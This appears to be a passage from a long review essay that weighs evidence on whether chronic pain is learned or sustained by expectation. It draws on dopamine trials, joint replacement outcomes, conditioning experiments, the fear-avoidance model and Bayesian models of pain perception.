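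A difference between the sexes is plausible, but the trial was small and showed no clear overall benefit, so the difference is best treated as a hypothesis to test in a larger trial. That trial would need to specify the expected difference in advance and recruit enough participants of both sexes to detect it.

The lack of a clear overall benefit counts against the simple idea that more dopamine prevents chronic pain, but the accumbens could still play a role. In mice, dopamine seems to reduce hypersensitivity when it quiets D2 cells in the medial shell, but it may make distress worse when it quiets D2 cells in the core. Levodopa could do both at once, because a pill cannot target one part of the accumbens. The evidence that dopamine is low to begin with is also mixed. Ziółkowska cites several studies that found less dopamine activity in the pathway to the medial shell after nerve injury,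 and others that found more.

A positive result would not have shown that the pain was learned either. Dopamine affects movement, mood and motivation as well as learning. To connect relief with learning, a trial would have to show that levodopa changed how patients learned, and that the patients whose learning changed most also had the most relief.

### Is the injury still sending signals?

The rodent experiments are limited because the animals' nerves had not healed. Zhou and colleagues removed about 5 millimetres from each branch they cut, to stop the ends from rejoining. Silencing or stimulating the circuit therefore changed how much pain an animal showed while the damage was still there. This supports the claim that the brain can amplify pain from a continuing source, but it is not evidence that the brain can keep pain going after the source has gone.

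Researchers could test that stronger claim in animals whose pain outlasted the injury and any signals from it. They could briefly alter the circuit with light and see whether the relief lasted after the light went off. If the pain returned immediately, that would suggest the circuit adjusts the pain's intensity rather than storing the pain.

The main rival account holds that chronic pain usually has a continuing source. Damaged tissue may go on stimulating nerves, or injured nerves may fire without any stimulus. The spinal cord may also have become sensitised, so that it magnifies ordinary signals. On this view, the changes in the accumbens could be consequences of pain, or could mainly affect how distressing and disabling it is. The work of Schwartz and colleagues fits this view well. So do experiments with drugs that block kappa-opioid receptors, which normally restrain dopamine release.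 Ziółkowska reports that these drugs restored lost motivation in animals with chronic pain but left their hypersensitivity unchanged.

According to one editorial that Willgens cites, spinal sensitisation may account for pain during and after an injury but is unlikely to be the single cause of chronic pain. A sensitised spinal cord may still need incoming signals to amplify. If so, blocking the nerves from a painful area should relieve the pain, even when the cord's amplification accounts for most of its intensity.

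Joint replacement comes close to a direct test in people. Many patients with severe osteoarthritis have been in pain for years, long enough to form a lasting memory of it. If the pain had become independent of the joint, most patients should still be in pain after the surgeon removes the joint's damaged surfaces.

Most patients do not have long-term pain after a hip or knee replacement for osteoarthritis. Beswick, Wylde and colleagues (2012) reviewed the evidence in *What proportion of patients report long-term pain after total hip or knee replacement for osteoarthritis?* In the best studies, at least 9 per cent of patients had an unfavourable pain outcome after a hip replacement, and about 20 per cent did after a knee replacement. Across all the studies, the figures ranged from about 7 to 23 per cent for hips and from 10 to 34 per cent for knees.

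Patients avoided a poor long-term result after roughly nine in ten hip replacements and eight in ten knee replacements, although some of these patients still had pain. Expectation may account for some of the relief, since patients know they have had the operation. Even so, results this good are hard to reconcile with the idea that years of pain usually leave a self-sustaining memory.

A supporter of the learning theory could reply that surgery allows a long series of painless movements, which patients did not have before, and that the brain could then unlearn the pain. This reply would be more convincing if patients improved gradually as they made more painless movements, and less convincing if the old pain disappeared as soon as the surgical wound had healed. A supporter who makes this reply also accepts that signals from the joint were maintaining the learned state.

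Patients whose pain persists are the better candidates for learned pain, but their pain has other possible causes. The operation can injure nerves, the new joint can become loose or infected, and some of the original pain may have come from the back or another joint. Poor outcomes are about twice as common after knee replacements as after hip replacements. Differences between the joints and operations might explain that gap, but a general tendency to learn pain would not obviously produce it.

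Researchers could scan patients before joint replacement to see whether accumbens connectivity predicts who still has pain a year later. They could then numb the nerves from the new joint in patients whose pain persists. If the pain disappeared, it must still have depended on signals from the joint. If it continued despite a complete block, its cause would have to be in the spinal cord or brain.

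### Inflammation and recovery

Recovery from back pain may depend on what happens in the body soon after the injury. In *Acute inflammatory response via neutrophil activation protects against the development of chronic pain* (2022), Parisien and colleagues followed 98 people with acute low back pain for three months and measured gene activity in immune cells from their blood. The activity of thousands of genes changed over the three months in people who recovered, but the researchers found no such changes in those whose pain persisted.

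Much of the difference involved neutrophils, white blood cells that arrive early at an injury and promote inflammation. People who recovered seemed to have had a stronger inflammatory response that then died down. This could have been a by-product of healing, so Parisien and colleagues tested the role of neutrophils in mice. When they removed neutrophils, pain took longer to resolve. Early treatment with a steroid or a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug eased pain at first but made it last longer. Other painkillers did not prolong it. Injections of neutrophils prevented the long-lasting pain that otherwise followed anti-inflammatory treatment.

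The researchers also found that people in UK Biobank with acute back pain were more likely to have lasting pain if they took non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs. This is weaker evidence than the mouse experiments, because people with worse injuries may be more likely to take the drugs. It would take a randomised trial to show that the drugs themselves delay recovery in people.

These results offer an explanation of who recovers that does not involve reward or learning. They also make the levodopa trial harder to interpret. Naproxen belongs to the class of drugs that prolonged pain in Parisien's mice, yet it was part of the combination that worked in the Northwestern rodents. The two sets of experiments used different injuries, drugs and timings, any of which might explain the conflict. Everyone in the levodopa trial took naproxen, so comparing the groups could not show whether naproxen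 helped or slowed recovery.

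## Can conditioning and avoidance keep pain going?

In classical conditioning, people learn that one event predicts another, such as the sound of a dentist's drill predicting pain. In operant conditioning, they learn from the results of their own actions, such as lying down to ease a sore back. Either kind of learning could increase fear, change behaviour or increase pain, and researchers have to measure these three effects separately.

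### Pairing a harmless cue with pain

In *Classically conditioned modulation of pain depends on stimulus intensity* (2022), Harvie, Poolman and colleagues showed 40 healthy volunteers two virtual reality scenes, one indoors and one in a forest. The volunteers received painful electric shocks to the feet in one scene and harmless vibrations in the other. The researchers then gave them shocks of three strengths in both scenes.

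The researchers left ten volunteers out of the main analysis, as planned, because they had not found the original shocks painful enough. The other 30 rated the strongest test shock at 4.76 out of 10 in the scene they associated with pain and 4.36 in the other. The two weaker shocks hurt about the same in both scenes. Harvie and colleagues had expected the scene to have a larger effect on the weaker shocks, since a cue might have more influence when the sensation is weak.

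Fear changed much more than pain did. Volunteers rated their fear at 4.0 out of 10 in the scene they associated with pain and 1.6 in the other. Those with a larger difference in fear tended to have a larger difference in pain, but fear accounted for only about 15 per cent of the variation in pain difference. *Fear-learning is altered in a mouse neuropathic pain model* also suggests that learned fear need not make the body more sensitive. Nerve injury made mice hypersensitive to touch and cold, but fear conditioning two weeks later did not change their sensitivity. With only eight mice in each group, the researchers could have missed a small effect.

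The rise in pain that Harvie and colleagues found is typical of such experiments. *Can pain or hyperalgesia be a classically conditioned response in humans?* (Madden, Harvie and colleagues, 2016) reviewed experiments that tried to produce or amplify pain by classical conditioning in healthy adults, excluding those that could not separate conditioning from verbal suggestion. In nine of the ten experiments on amplification, a painful stimulus hurt more after conditioning. The average increase in the eight with full data was 7.4 points out of 100 (95 per cent confidence interval 4.0 to 10.8). Clinicians usually consider a change meaningful only if it is at least 20 points, or 30 per cent.

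Conditioning can also reduce pain. In *Classical conditioning without verbal suggestions elicits placebo analgesia and nocebo hyperalgesia*, learned cues raised ratings of the same shock by 0.35 points in one group and lowered them by 0.41 points in another. The effects can be larger when researchers also tell people what the cues mean. *How Instructions, Learning, and Expectations Shape Pain and Neurobiological Responses* (Atlas, 2023) describes an experiment in which the same medium heat hurt 20 per cent less after a cue for low pain than after a cue for high pain.

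Cues may affect how large an area of pain people feel. In *Pain distribution can be determined by classical conditioning*, volunteers learned that one cue came before shocks from two electrodes and another before a shock from one. Later, a shock from a single electrode seemed to cover a wider area if it followed the two-electrode cue. This could be relevant to pain that spreads beyond the original injury, although the experiment tested only a small patch of skin.

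### Can a cue make a harmless sensation hurt?

Madden and colleagues found only three experiments on whether a cue can make a harmless stimulus painful, and those experiments had conflicting results. *Modulating pain thresholds through classical conditioning* (Traxler, Madden and colleagues, 2019) tested this using vibrations as cues. The researchers attached two small vibrating motors to each volunteer's lower back, one above and one below a pair of electrodes. One vibration always came with a painful shock and the other with a painless one. They then combined each vibration with a shock close to the volunteer's pain threshold.

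The 45 volunteers called the borderline shock painful on 81.5 per cent of trials with the pain-associated vibration and 72.7 per cent of trials with the other. The effect did not depend on whether volunteers had noticed which vibration came with pain, so they probably weren't just giving the expected answer. However, the shock usually hurt with either vibration, whereas a truly borderline shock should have hurt about half the time.

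In the same experiment, however, when volunteers adjusted the shock to their own pain threshold, they chose almost the same current with either vibration. The pain-associated vibration also didn't hurt on its own. An earlier experiment with laser pulses had found a similar conditioning effect on borderline stimuli, but one with heat had not, so even this limited form of conditioned pain is not fully reliable.

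### Can a cue hurt on its own?

Early evidence that a cue alone can cause pain was weak. In 1940, the psychologist Clarence Leuba reported pairing cues with painful stimuli while people were under hypnosis. After waking, two of the four participants said they felt a prick when given the cue alone.

Kang, Van Ryckeghem and colleagues (2023), in *In search of conditioned pain*, ran a more careful set of three experiments with a total of 72 healthy volunteers. Volunteers wore a virtual reality headset that showed their own hands on a table and an experimenter reaching out with a blue or yellow pen. A tap from one pen often came with a shock that felt like a pinprick, while a tap from the other never did. Volunteers had to say "yes" whenever they felt a shock, and the researchers counted how often they said it when no shock had occurred.

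In the first experiment, the pen tapped the table beside the hand. In the second, it appeared to touch the hand. In the third, the researchers also told volunteers that one of the pens would cause pain.

| Experiment | False reports with the painful pen | False reports with the safe pen |
|---|---|---|
| Tap beside the hand | 8 of 920 trials (0.9%) | 6 of 1,472 (0.4%) |
| Tap on the hand | 16 of 1,120 (1.4%) | 6 of 1,792 (0.3%) |
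| Tap on the hand, with a warning of pain | 33 of 840 (3.9%) | 22 of 1,344 (1.6%) |

The first experiment gave no reliable evidence of conditioned pain, but false reports were significantly more common with the painful pen in the other two. Kang and colleagues concluded that conditioned pain may exist, though probably only in rare cases or particular situations.

Even this may overstate the result, because volunteers may have been biased towards answering "yes" to the painful pen. That pen brought a shock on about four in ten test trials, so a volunteer unsure about a faint tingle had good reason to answer "yes" to it and not to the other. Kang and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule out this bias. Volunteers also falsely reported shocks from the safe pen about five times as often in the third experiment as in the second, although it never brought a shock in either. The warning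 may have made people readier to say "yes". The researchers did not ask how much each supposed shock hurt, so it is unclear whether volunteers felt pain at all.

The experiments are more convincing about fear. In the third experiment, healthy volunteers rated their fear of the painful pen at 2.3 out of 10, against 0.5 for the safe pen, and expected shocks from it much more. Yet when no shock came, they correctly stayed silent on 96 per cent of trials with the painful pen, so expecting pain rarely led them even to report it.

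In unusual circumstances, the harmless approach of an object does seem able to cause pain. Kang and colleagues cite the case of a 46-year-old man who had had a stroke in the right parietal cortex. With his eyes closed, he felt nothing when a doctor pricked his arm. With his eyes open, he reported burning pain and pulled his arm away as a pen-like object approached. But his brain was damaged, so his case does not show that ordinary conditioning can do the same. Researchers still disagree about whether it can, and in 2024 Crombez, Kang and colleagues continued the debate in *Reply to Cohen et al. (2024)*.

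### When fear spreads too far

People who hurt their back lifting a crate often become careful about similar movements. Psychologists call this spread of a learned response "generalization." It saves people from having to learn about every dangerous movement separately, but it can also make them afraid of safe ones.

In *Generalization Gradients in Cued and Contextual Pain-Related Fear*, Meulders, Vandebroek and colleagues (2013) developed a way to test this. Healthy volunteers made two arm movements, one of which led to a painful stimulus. They then tried six new movements that resembled the painful one to varying degrees. In *Symposia Abstracts*, a collection of conference summaries, Ann Meulders reports that healthy people's fear spread to movements that felt similar to the painful one, while in patients with fibromyalgia, fear of a new movement did not depend on how similar it was to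 the painful one.

Fear can also spread between activities that feel different but belong to the same category. For example, someone who hurts their back while digging might become afraid of gardening in general. Vandael, Vervliet and colleagues (2023) report in *Excessive generalization of pain-related avoidance behavior* that experiments have found that fear spreads excessively in several chronic pain conditions.

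The review *Classical conditioning differences associated with chronic pain* found that patients tended to distinguish cues for pain from cues for safety less clearly than healthy people did. Their expectation of pain also fell less steeply as new cues became less like the painful one. This evidence was preliminary. The review covered seven studies with 129 patients in total, and no meta-analysis could combine more than four studies because they measured different things, so any estimate of the size of the difference is imprecise.

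*Learning to predict pain* compared how people with persistent neck pain and pain-free people learned to predict pain in a scenario about a neck problem. The patients expected more pain than the pain-free group from the safe cue but less from the dangerous one, so they had not simply learned too much from pain. When the dangerous cue stopped predicting pain, the patients unlearned the connection as well as the pain-free group did. This fits poorly with Apkarian's definition of chronic pain as an inability to extinguish a memory of pain, although the task measured expectations rather than pain.

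Poor concentration could produce the same pattern. Suppose people who follow the task rate the chance of pain at 90 per cent for the dangerous cue and 10 per cent for the safe one. If a quarter of the patients lose track and answer 50 per cent to everything, the patients' averages will be 80 and 20 per cent. As a group, they will seem to have trouble learning about safety, although three-quarters of them learned normally. Vandael and colleagues note that chronic pain often occurs alongside impaired attention and working memory.

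### Rewards for pain behaviour

The American psychologist Wilbert Fordyce argued that operant conditioning could maintain what he called pain behaviours, such as sighing, grimacing and resting. According to *New Insights into the Pathophysiology and Treatment of Fibromyalgia*, he thought these behaviours could increase when they bring rewards or relief while healthy behaviour goes unrewarded.

For example, when a man with back pain groans as he gets up, his wife brings him tea. When he lies down, his back hurts less. When he walks to the shop, nobody says anything. Over several months he may learn to groan and rest more and walk less, although he has not learned the pain itself. This can happen without him pretending or even knowing that he has changed.

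Some researchers have tested whether reinforcement can change pain itself by praising people for rating a stimulus as more or less painful. *Emotional and Motivational Pain Processing*, a review, notes that people may learn to give higher ratings without feeling more pain. In one such experiment, people with chronic back pain and healthy people learned equally well to change their ratings, but when the reinforcement stopped, the patients were slower to return to their earlier ratings.

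The researchers also recorded the brain's electrical response to the stimulus. In patients who had earned rewards for higher ratings, an early part of the response, about 150 milliseconds after the stimulus, remained strong after the rewards stopped. A later part faded normally. The strong early response suggests that more than the patients' ratings had changed. But paying closer attention to a stimulus can also change the brain's response to it, so the early response is not direct evidence that they felt more pain.

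Pain relief may be a better reward than praise because it doesn't depend on anyone approving of a pain rating. If a heated plate cools slightly whenever a person reacts as if the heat had become stronger, each reaction brings relief, and the person may gradually become more sensitive to the heat. According to *Emotional and Motivational Pain Processing*, several experiments have found that relief can produce learned changes in how people perceive pain. These findings are some of the best evidence that operant learning can affect perception as well as behaviour.

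It is less clear which part of the pain changes. In *Differential Operant Conditioning of Emotional‐Motivational and Sensory‐Discriminative Pain Responses* (2025), Flury, Löffler and colleagues point out that conditioning may affect how unpleasant pain is without affecting how intense it is, or the reverse. Fordyce's account has also had more influence than its evidence justified. In *Pain rewarded* (2018), Adamczyk, Luedtke and colleagues wrote that many clinicians and researchers had taken the idea for granted although nobody had systematically reviewed the experiments.

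### The fear-avoidance cycle

The fear-avoidance model, which the psychologists Johan Vlaeyen and Steven Linton helped to develop, combines both kinds of learning. Suppose a woman hurts her back while lifting a crate:

1. She takes the pain as a sign of serious damage. Psychologists call this catastrophizing.
2. She becomes afraid of pain and of movements that might cause it.
3. She stops bending and lifting. Each time the expected pain does not come, she feels relieved, which reinforces the avoidance.
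4. Her back heals, but she doesn't find out, because she no longer makes the movements that would show her.
5. She gives up more activities and becomes less confident and more disabled. She also has less to take her mind off the pain, and the pain that remains confirms her fears.

Someone who is less frightened at the start returns to normal activities, finds them safe and leaves the cycle of fear and avoidance. Avoidance helps while an injury is healing and becomes harmful only if it continues afterwards.

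The laboratory evidence is strongest for the middle of the cycle. People readily learn to fear a movement that leads to pain, and healthy people also avoid similar movements. There is less evidence about avoidance in patients. As of 2023, Vandael and colleagues knew of no experiments on whether people with chronic pain generalize their avoidance too widely. Measuring fear is not a substitute for measuring avoidance, because people sometimes do things that frighten them.

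It is harder to establish whether fear comes before lasting pain or follows it. According to *The role of expectations, control and reward in the development of pain*, fear-avoidance beliefs predict later pain and disability, and other measures do not fully explain this link. This supports the fear-avoidance model, but frequent and intense pain also makes people more fearful. A bad injury could therefore cause both the early fear and the later pain.

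Adjusting for the pain people report at the start might not solve this problem. Suppose fear has no effect and later pain depends only on how severe the injury is. Suppose also that early pain ratings and fear scores are both imperfect measures of severity, with as much random variation as real variation. Pain ratings alone would then explain half of the variation in later pain, while pain ratings and fear scores together would explain two-thirds. Fear would seem to contribute independently to later pain, but only because fear scores provided a second measure of severity.

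A better test would measure catastrophizing, fear, avoidance, disability and pain every few days from the injury onward. If the model is right, fear should rise before avoidance, and avoidance before disability. Researchers would also need to reduce fear in some patients and see whether avoidance and disability changed, as trials of exposure therapy try to do. Evidence that an early return to work helps people recover from back pain fits the model, but people with milder injuries may go back sooner. Returning to work might also help by distracting people from their pain.

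Supporters of the model have responded to some of its difficulties by giving more weight to what people want. Vandael and colleagues describe experiments in which the chance to win money made people avoid painful movements less, without necessarily making them less afraid. Similarly, a father who is afraid of bending may still pick up his child. This explains why some frightened patients stay active, but it also makes the model harder to disprove, because researchers would have to measure patients' other goals as well as their fear. The revised model could also explain why the reluctance to work for small rewards that Alldritt and colleagues found might matter in chronic pain, since patients who are less attracted to other goals would have less reason to risk pain.

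### Why learned fear may outlast learned pain

Of the four claims about learned pain, these results best support the claim that learning maintains disability. People easily learn to fear and avoid movements, which could keep them inactive after an injury has healed. But most of the experiments measured fear or expectation over an hour or two, not what patients could do in daily life. The evidence that poor learning raises the risk of chronic pain is weaker, because the studies of safety learning compared people who already had chronic pain with people who did not.

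Conditioning can also amplify pain, but the known effect is small. The average increase in Madden and colleagues' review is about a seventh of the pain that Apkarian's patients with persisting back pain still reported after a year. The effect could be larger in real life, where an injury may hurt far more often than any experiment allows, and more intensely. Harvie and colleagues found a conditioned increase only in volunteers who had felt enough pain while learning.

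The claim that pain no longer needs any input requires much more evidence. Kang and colleagues kept giving shocks throughout the test phase, so even the few false reports occurred while the painful pen was still causing real pain. Those reports don't show that conditioned pain can last once the original pain has stopped.

A small addition to the prediction-error rule shows why this is difficult. Let V be the pain that someone has learned to expect from bending, and N the pain that signals from the back would cause on their own. If the learned association adds a fraction c of the expected pain, then

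pain felt = N + c × V

As the person keeps bending, V approaches the pain they feel, which settles at N / (1 − c). If N is 40 and c is 0.15, the pain settles at about 47. That increase of 7 points is close to the average in Madden and colleagues' review.

If the back then heals completely, N is 0 and the next bend causes a pain of 0.15 × 47, or about 7. The person expected 47, so V falls. With a learning rate of 0.2, the pain from bending drops below 1 out of 100 after 11 more bends. The learned pain would last much longer if c were 0.9, but the original pain would then have been ten times the original N. The brain may not follow such a simple rule, but any theory of self-sustaining pain has to explain why the lack of new input does not gradually correct the expectation.

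Avoidance could explain why bending still frightens the person and hurts a little on the rare occasions when they try it. If they stop bending, V stays at 47 and the fear can last indefinitely. But avoidance does not explain why their back hurts while they are sitting still, because a movement they never make cannot cause them pain. If the feeling of sitting had become a cue for pain, the person would encounter it every day, and the learned pain should fade.

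## How could the brain go on perceiving pain because it expects it?

Predictive theories of pain suggest that the brain combines signals from the body with what it already expects, and the person feels the result. A strong enough expectation could then make a harmless signal hurt, and that pain would seem to confirm the expectation. This could explain back pain that continues while someone sits still. Conditioning has trouble explaining such pain because every painless hour should weaken the learned association, but if expectation can produce pain, the person may never have a painless hour.

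### Pain as a best estimate

Signals from the body are often ambiguous. A twinge in the back could come from an injured disc or from an hour in a bad chair. Predictive theories hold that the brain perceives by inferring such causes. It starts with a prior, the expectation it holds before new evidence, and adjusts it when signals arrive. The size of the adjustment depends on precision, the inverse of variance. A noisy signal has low precision, so it changes the prior little. A prior need not be conscious, and people usually notice only the resulting perception.

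If expectation and signal are on the same pain scale, and the uncertainty in each follows a bell curve, the best estimate is a precision-weighted mean:

pain felt = (prior precision × expected pain + signal precision × signal) / (prior precision + signal precision)

For example, a man and a woman might both receive the same weak signal of 20 out of 100, with a precision of 1. He expects a pain of 10, with a prior precision of 3, so he feels (3 × 10 + 1 × 20) / 4 = 12.5, a mild ache. She expects 80 with the same prior precision, so she feels (3 × 80 + 1 × 20) / 4 = 65, which is severe pain. If she were less sure, with a prior precision of 1, she would feel 50.

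The same formula can be written as a prediction-error rule:

pain felt = expected pain + K × (signal − expected pain)

K is the signal's share of the total precision, here a quarter. It works like the learning rate α, except that it affects what the person feels now as well as what they expect next time.

Christian Büchel and colleagues applied this idea to placebo pain relief in 2014. They proposed that the brain infers pain from past experience and cues as well as from incoming signals, according to *Modeling Learning Patterns to Predict Placebo Analgesic Effects*. In *A Bayesian Perspective on Sensory and Cognitive Integration in Pain Perception*, Anchisi and Zanon (2015) built a similar model that agreed with experimental data on placebo relief. Büchel later combined the idea with the fear-avoidance model and learned helplessness, the passivity that can develop when people have no control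 over unpleasant events, in *The role of expectations, control and reward in the development of pain*.

There is good evidence that expectations affect pain in the short term, and some evidence that their precision matters. Atlas describes experiments in which cues changed pain more when they predicted a definite outcome than when they left it uncertain. In another experiment, more precise expectations of relief were associated with greater placebo relief. *Placebo and nocebo effects on pain* (Zamfira, Fassina and colleagues, 2026) reports that painkillers also work much less well when patients do not know they are receiving them. (In a nocebo effect, people feel worse because they expect to.) All of this evidence concerns pain that is caused by a stimulus and lasts for minutes or hours.

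### Why a wrong expectation should correct itself

In the standard version of the theory, each estimate becomes the expectation for the next signal. The woman who expects a pain of 80 should therefore recover quickly once her back has healed. Each harmless signal, with a value of 0 and a precision of 1, lowers her expectation. It also adds 1 to her prior precision, because she now has more evidence. After n such signals she expects

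80 × 3 / (3 + n)

That is 60 after one signal, 40 after three and 8 after 27. Signals from the back arrive all day, so at this rate she would be nearly free of pain by the evening. A theory of chronic pain has to explain what protects the expectation from this evidence, and there are three main candidates.

The most popular explanation is that the prior is too precise. If the woman's prior precision were 300, it would take 300 harmless signals to halve her expectation. Years of pain might produce such a prior, since every painful day adds evidence. But even a very precise prior only delays recovery. Years of arthritis should also produce one, yet most people with arthritis do well after joint replacement. A brain that allowed for the possibility of healing would also give older evidence less weight, which would stop the prior from becoming so precise.

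Active inference, a more ambitious version of the theory, offers a way around this problem. It holds that people can reduce prediction errors by acting on the world as well as by changing their beliefs. *Consciousness in active inference* (Deane, 2021) explains that some expectations, such as that of a normal body temperature, are so precise that perception does not revise them. An overheated person looks for shade rather than coming to expect a higher temperature. If an expectation of pain were equally precise, harmless signals would not change it. *A Bayesian model for chronic pain* (Eckert, Pabst and Endres, 2022) gives the example of a child with chronic stomach pain who keeps picking at her abdomen and so produces the sensations she expects.

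Noisy bodily signals would have much the same effect as an over-precise prior, because only the ratio of the two precisions matters. If the precision of the woman's signals fell from 1 to 0.01, her original prior, with a precision of 3, would be as hard to shift as a prior with a precision of 300 would be with her original signals. Researchers could still distinguish the two by testing how well someone can tell a slightly stronger stimulus from a slightly weaker one. Noisy signals should make this harder, whereas an over-precise prior would pull both sensations towards the expectation without making them harder to tell apart.

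The brain may also give too little weight to clear signals from the body. Many predictive theorists equate attention with an increase in precision, which gives a signal more weight, so paying attention to the body should bring pain closer to the actual signal. Johnston, Atlas and Wager (2012), in *Opposing Effects of Expectancy and Somatic Focus on Pain*, tested something close to this with painful heat. Attention to the body reduced pain, and reduced it more when people expected a lot of pain. The larger reduction fits the theory, but the overall reduction fits less well, because attention should increase pain when people expect too little of it.

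### Learning more from evidence that fits

The third candidate is biased learning. The University of Amsterdam's *Expectations influence both pain perception and learning about pain* (2018) quotes an example from the psychologist Marieke Jepma. After an operation, a patient expects walking to hurt. One day it doesn't, but the patient puts this down to chance rather than recovery.

Jepma, Koban and colleagues (2018), in *Behavioural and neural evidence for self-reinforcing expectancy effects on pain*, looked for this bias in two experiments. *Hacking the Predictive Mind* appears to describe the same procedure. Participants first saw abstract shapes alongside drawings of thermometers showing a low or high temperature. Later, each shape came before painful heat on the forearm or lower leg, but its strength did not depend on the shape. Participants rated how much pain they expected and how much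 they felt, while a scanner recorded their brain activity.

Participants' pain ratings and brain responses to the heat shifted towards what the shape had led them to expect. The pain they felt then influenced what they expected the next time they saw that shape. Tor Wager, the senior researcher, called this a positive feedback loop in a press release from the Association of American Universities.

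The feedback loop alone would not sustain a false expectation. If people felt pain halfway between the expectation and the signal, and learned from what they felt with a learning rate of 0.4, the expectation would still move a fifth of the way towards the signal each time. The loop would halve the speed of learning, but the expectation would still converge on the signal.

But Jepma, Koban and colleagues also found a confirmation bias. Participants changed their expectations more after heat that hurt more than expected if the shape stood for high heat, and after heat that hurt less than expected if it stood for low heat. This bias can keep an expectation wrong indefinitely, provided the pain signals vary. For example, if the signal is 20 half the time and 40 the other half, an unbiased learner ends up expecting 30 on average. Someone with a learning rate of 0.3 for evidence that fits a high-pain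 cue, and 0.1 for evidence against it, ends up expecting 35 on average. With a low-pain cue and the opposite bias, they end up expecting 25, so the two expectations stay apart even though the same heat follows both cues.

By the same calculation, if the injury has healed and the back now produces only ordinary twinges, half of them 0 and half 20, the biased learner ends up expecting 15 instead of 10. If the signals stop altogether, every error lowers the expectation until it reaches zero. Biased learning could therefore make minor aches hurt more than they should for years, but it could not keep severe pain going by itself.

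Other experiments support the bias. In a Dartmouth College experiment described by Neuroscience News, Yazdanpanah and colleagues found that information about other people's experiences affected how participants felt about their own pain, other people's pain and mental effort. Participants learned less from outcomes that contradicted this information than from outcomes that agreed with it. In *How expectancy violations facilitate learning to cope with pain*, people whose expectations were confirmed adjusted them more than people whose expectations were contradicted, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.046). However, large pleasant surprises were associated with better tolerance of pain and better coping a week later. People may therefore learn more from a surprise than their ratings on the day suggest.

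The bias can also be reasonable. If a thermometer shows 50 degrees on a winter morning, it is probably broken, and it would be a mistake to change one's view of the weather. To call the bias a cause of chronic pain, researchers would have to show that it is stronger in people whose pain later persists. Jepma, Koban and colleagues gave everyone painful heat throughout, so their results are about how much a stimulus hurts and don't show whether pain can continue without one.

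### A simulated patient who always infers pain

Eckert and colleagues combined a high expectation of pain with uninformative signals in a hidden Markov model. In this kind of model, a hidden state changes from one time step to the next, and an observer has to infer it from signals. Here the state is either pain or no pain, and the signal is either noxious or harmless. The observer's belief is the probability it gives to pain. Petrowski and Gašić (2026), in *Exploration Through Introspection*, later used the model in artificial agents and published these values, adapted from the original:

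| Probability | Normal observer | Chronic observer |
|---|---|---|
| Pain at the next step, if in pain now | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Pain at the next step, if not in pain now | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Noxious signal, if in pain | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Noxious signal, if not in pain | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Without any signals, the normal observer's belief p settles where p = 0.3p + 0.2(1 − p), which gives 0.222. When a signal arrives, Bayes' rule weights each state by how likely the signal would be in that state:

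After a noxious signal: 0.222 × 0.8 / (0.222 × 0.8 + 0.778 × 0.1) = 0.70

After a harmless signal: 0.222 × 0.2 / (0.222 × 0.2 + 0.778 × 0.9) = 0.06

The normal observer therefore reacts strongly to both kinds of signal. The chronic observer's belief settles at 0.778, and a noxious signal leaves it there:

0.778 × 0.6 / (0.778 × 0.6 + 0.222 × 0.6) = 0.778

The 0.6 cancels out because it is the same in both states. A harmless signal has a probability of 0.4 in both states, so that cancels out too, and the belief stays at 0.78 whichever signal the body sends.

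Eckert and colleagues start the two observers at 0.2 and 0.9 in their text, instead of 0.22 and 0.78. This makes little difference, because with the values in the table a belief of 0.9 falls to 0.79 at the next step and then to 0.78. In one simulation, both observers received five noxious signals and later seven harmless ones, in a series repeated 40 times. The healthy observer's belief in pain rose and then fell sharply. The chronic observer's belief started near its maximum and hardly moved.

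Eckert and colleagues gave the chronic observer its high expectation and ambiguous signals from the start. Both observers updated their probabilities after each series, but the researchers did not simulate a healthy observer becoming chronic. The model therefore shows which beliefs would keep pain going, but not how a person would acquire them. Petrowski and Gašić kept the probabilities fixed, so their observers could not learn them either.

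Learning can even make the chronic observer worse. Suppose, in a simplified version, that its record for each state starts with 20 signals, 8 of them harmless, and that it then receives 20 more harmless signals. It puts the probability of pain at 0.78, so it credits about 15.6 of the new signals to pain and 4.4 to no pain. Harmless signals now make up 66 per cent of its record for pain, but only 51 per cent of its record for no pain, so the next harmless signal raises the probability of pain from 0.78 to 0.82. The observer comes to treat harmless signals as a sign of pain because it has only its own estimate of which state it is in. Eckert and colleagues likewise report that their model comes to associate harmless signals with pain, and compare this to allodynia.

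Petrowski and Gašić misleadingly call the chronic observer's transitions "sticky". The observer gives pain a probability of 0.8 at the next step if it is in pain now and 0.7 if it is not, so its present state hardly matters. This models an expectation of pain that keeps returning more than of pain that persists. An observer with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 would expect each state to last, and without signals its belief that it is in pain would settle at 0.5. Patients who dread that their pain will never end might need a different model from those who dread that it will return.

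Eckert and colleagues also simulated pain that resists treatment. They fixed the transitions so that the belief in pain would return to 0.7, then presented ten harmless signals over fifty steps. The belief dipped slightly and rose again when the signals were ambiguous, but it fell faster and stayed low for longer when they were informative. In this model, expecting pain to return hinders treatment much less if the observer can tell a harmless signal from a noxious one.

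### Do patients rely more on their expectations?

If an over-precise prior maintains chronic pain, patients should give their expectations more weight than healthy people do, at least for sensations like their own pain. Researchers can test this directly by showing both groups cues that create known expectations, following every cue with the same heat, and measuring how much the ratings change. If someone rates the heat at 42 after expecting 30, and at 48 after expecting 60, their rating has moved 6 points for a 30-point difference in expectation, so their prior has a weight of 0.2.

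There is little direct evidence of this kind. Eckert and colleagues write that empirical studies suggest patients may rely on expectations instead of attending to bodily signals, but the two works they cite are a review of placebo and related effects and a Bayesian theory of what doctors once called hysteria. They left comparing patients with healthy people to future work, which they expect to show differences in priors, transitions and the reliability of signals. They also recommend checking whether a simpler model fits just as well.

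Less direct evidence is mixed. Patients with neck pain made mistakes about safe and dangerous cues, but these look more like poor discrimination than a general expectation of pain. In Apkarian's experiments, patients with chronic back pain rated painful heat much as healthy people did. The theory could still hold if only their prior expectation of pain in the back is too strong, which is reasonable but has to be tested on the back. Eckert and colleagues predict lower pain thresholds in patients, but a sensitised spinal cord would also lower them.

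Atlas reviews a study that is more relevant to how expectations persist. People with damage to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex were no more sensitive to pain than healthy people, but cues changed their expectations more and had a larger effect on how much medium heat hurt. The researchers suspected that these people failed to update their expectations when the heat did not match the cue. The study links prediction to the part of the cortex that interests Apkarian's group. However, it suggests that expectations persist when this region does too little, and it did not concern chronic pain.

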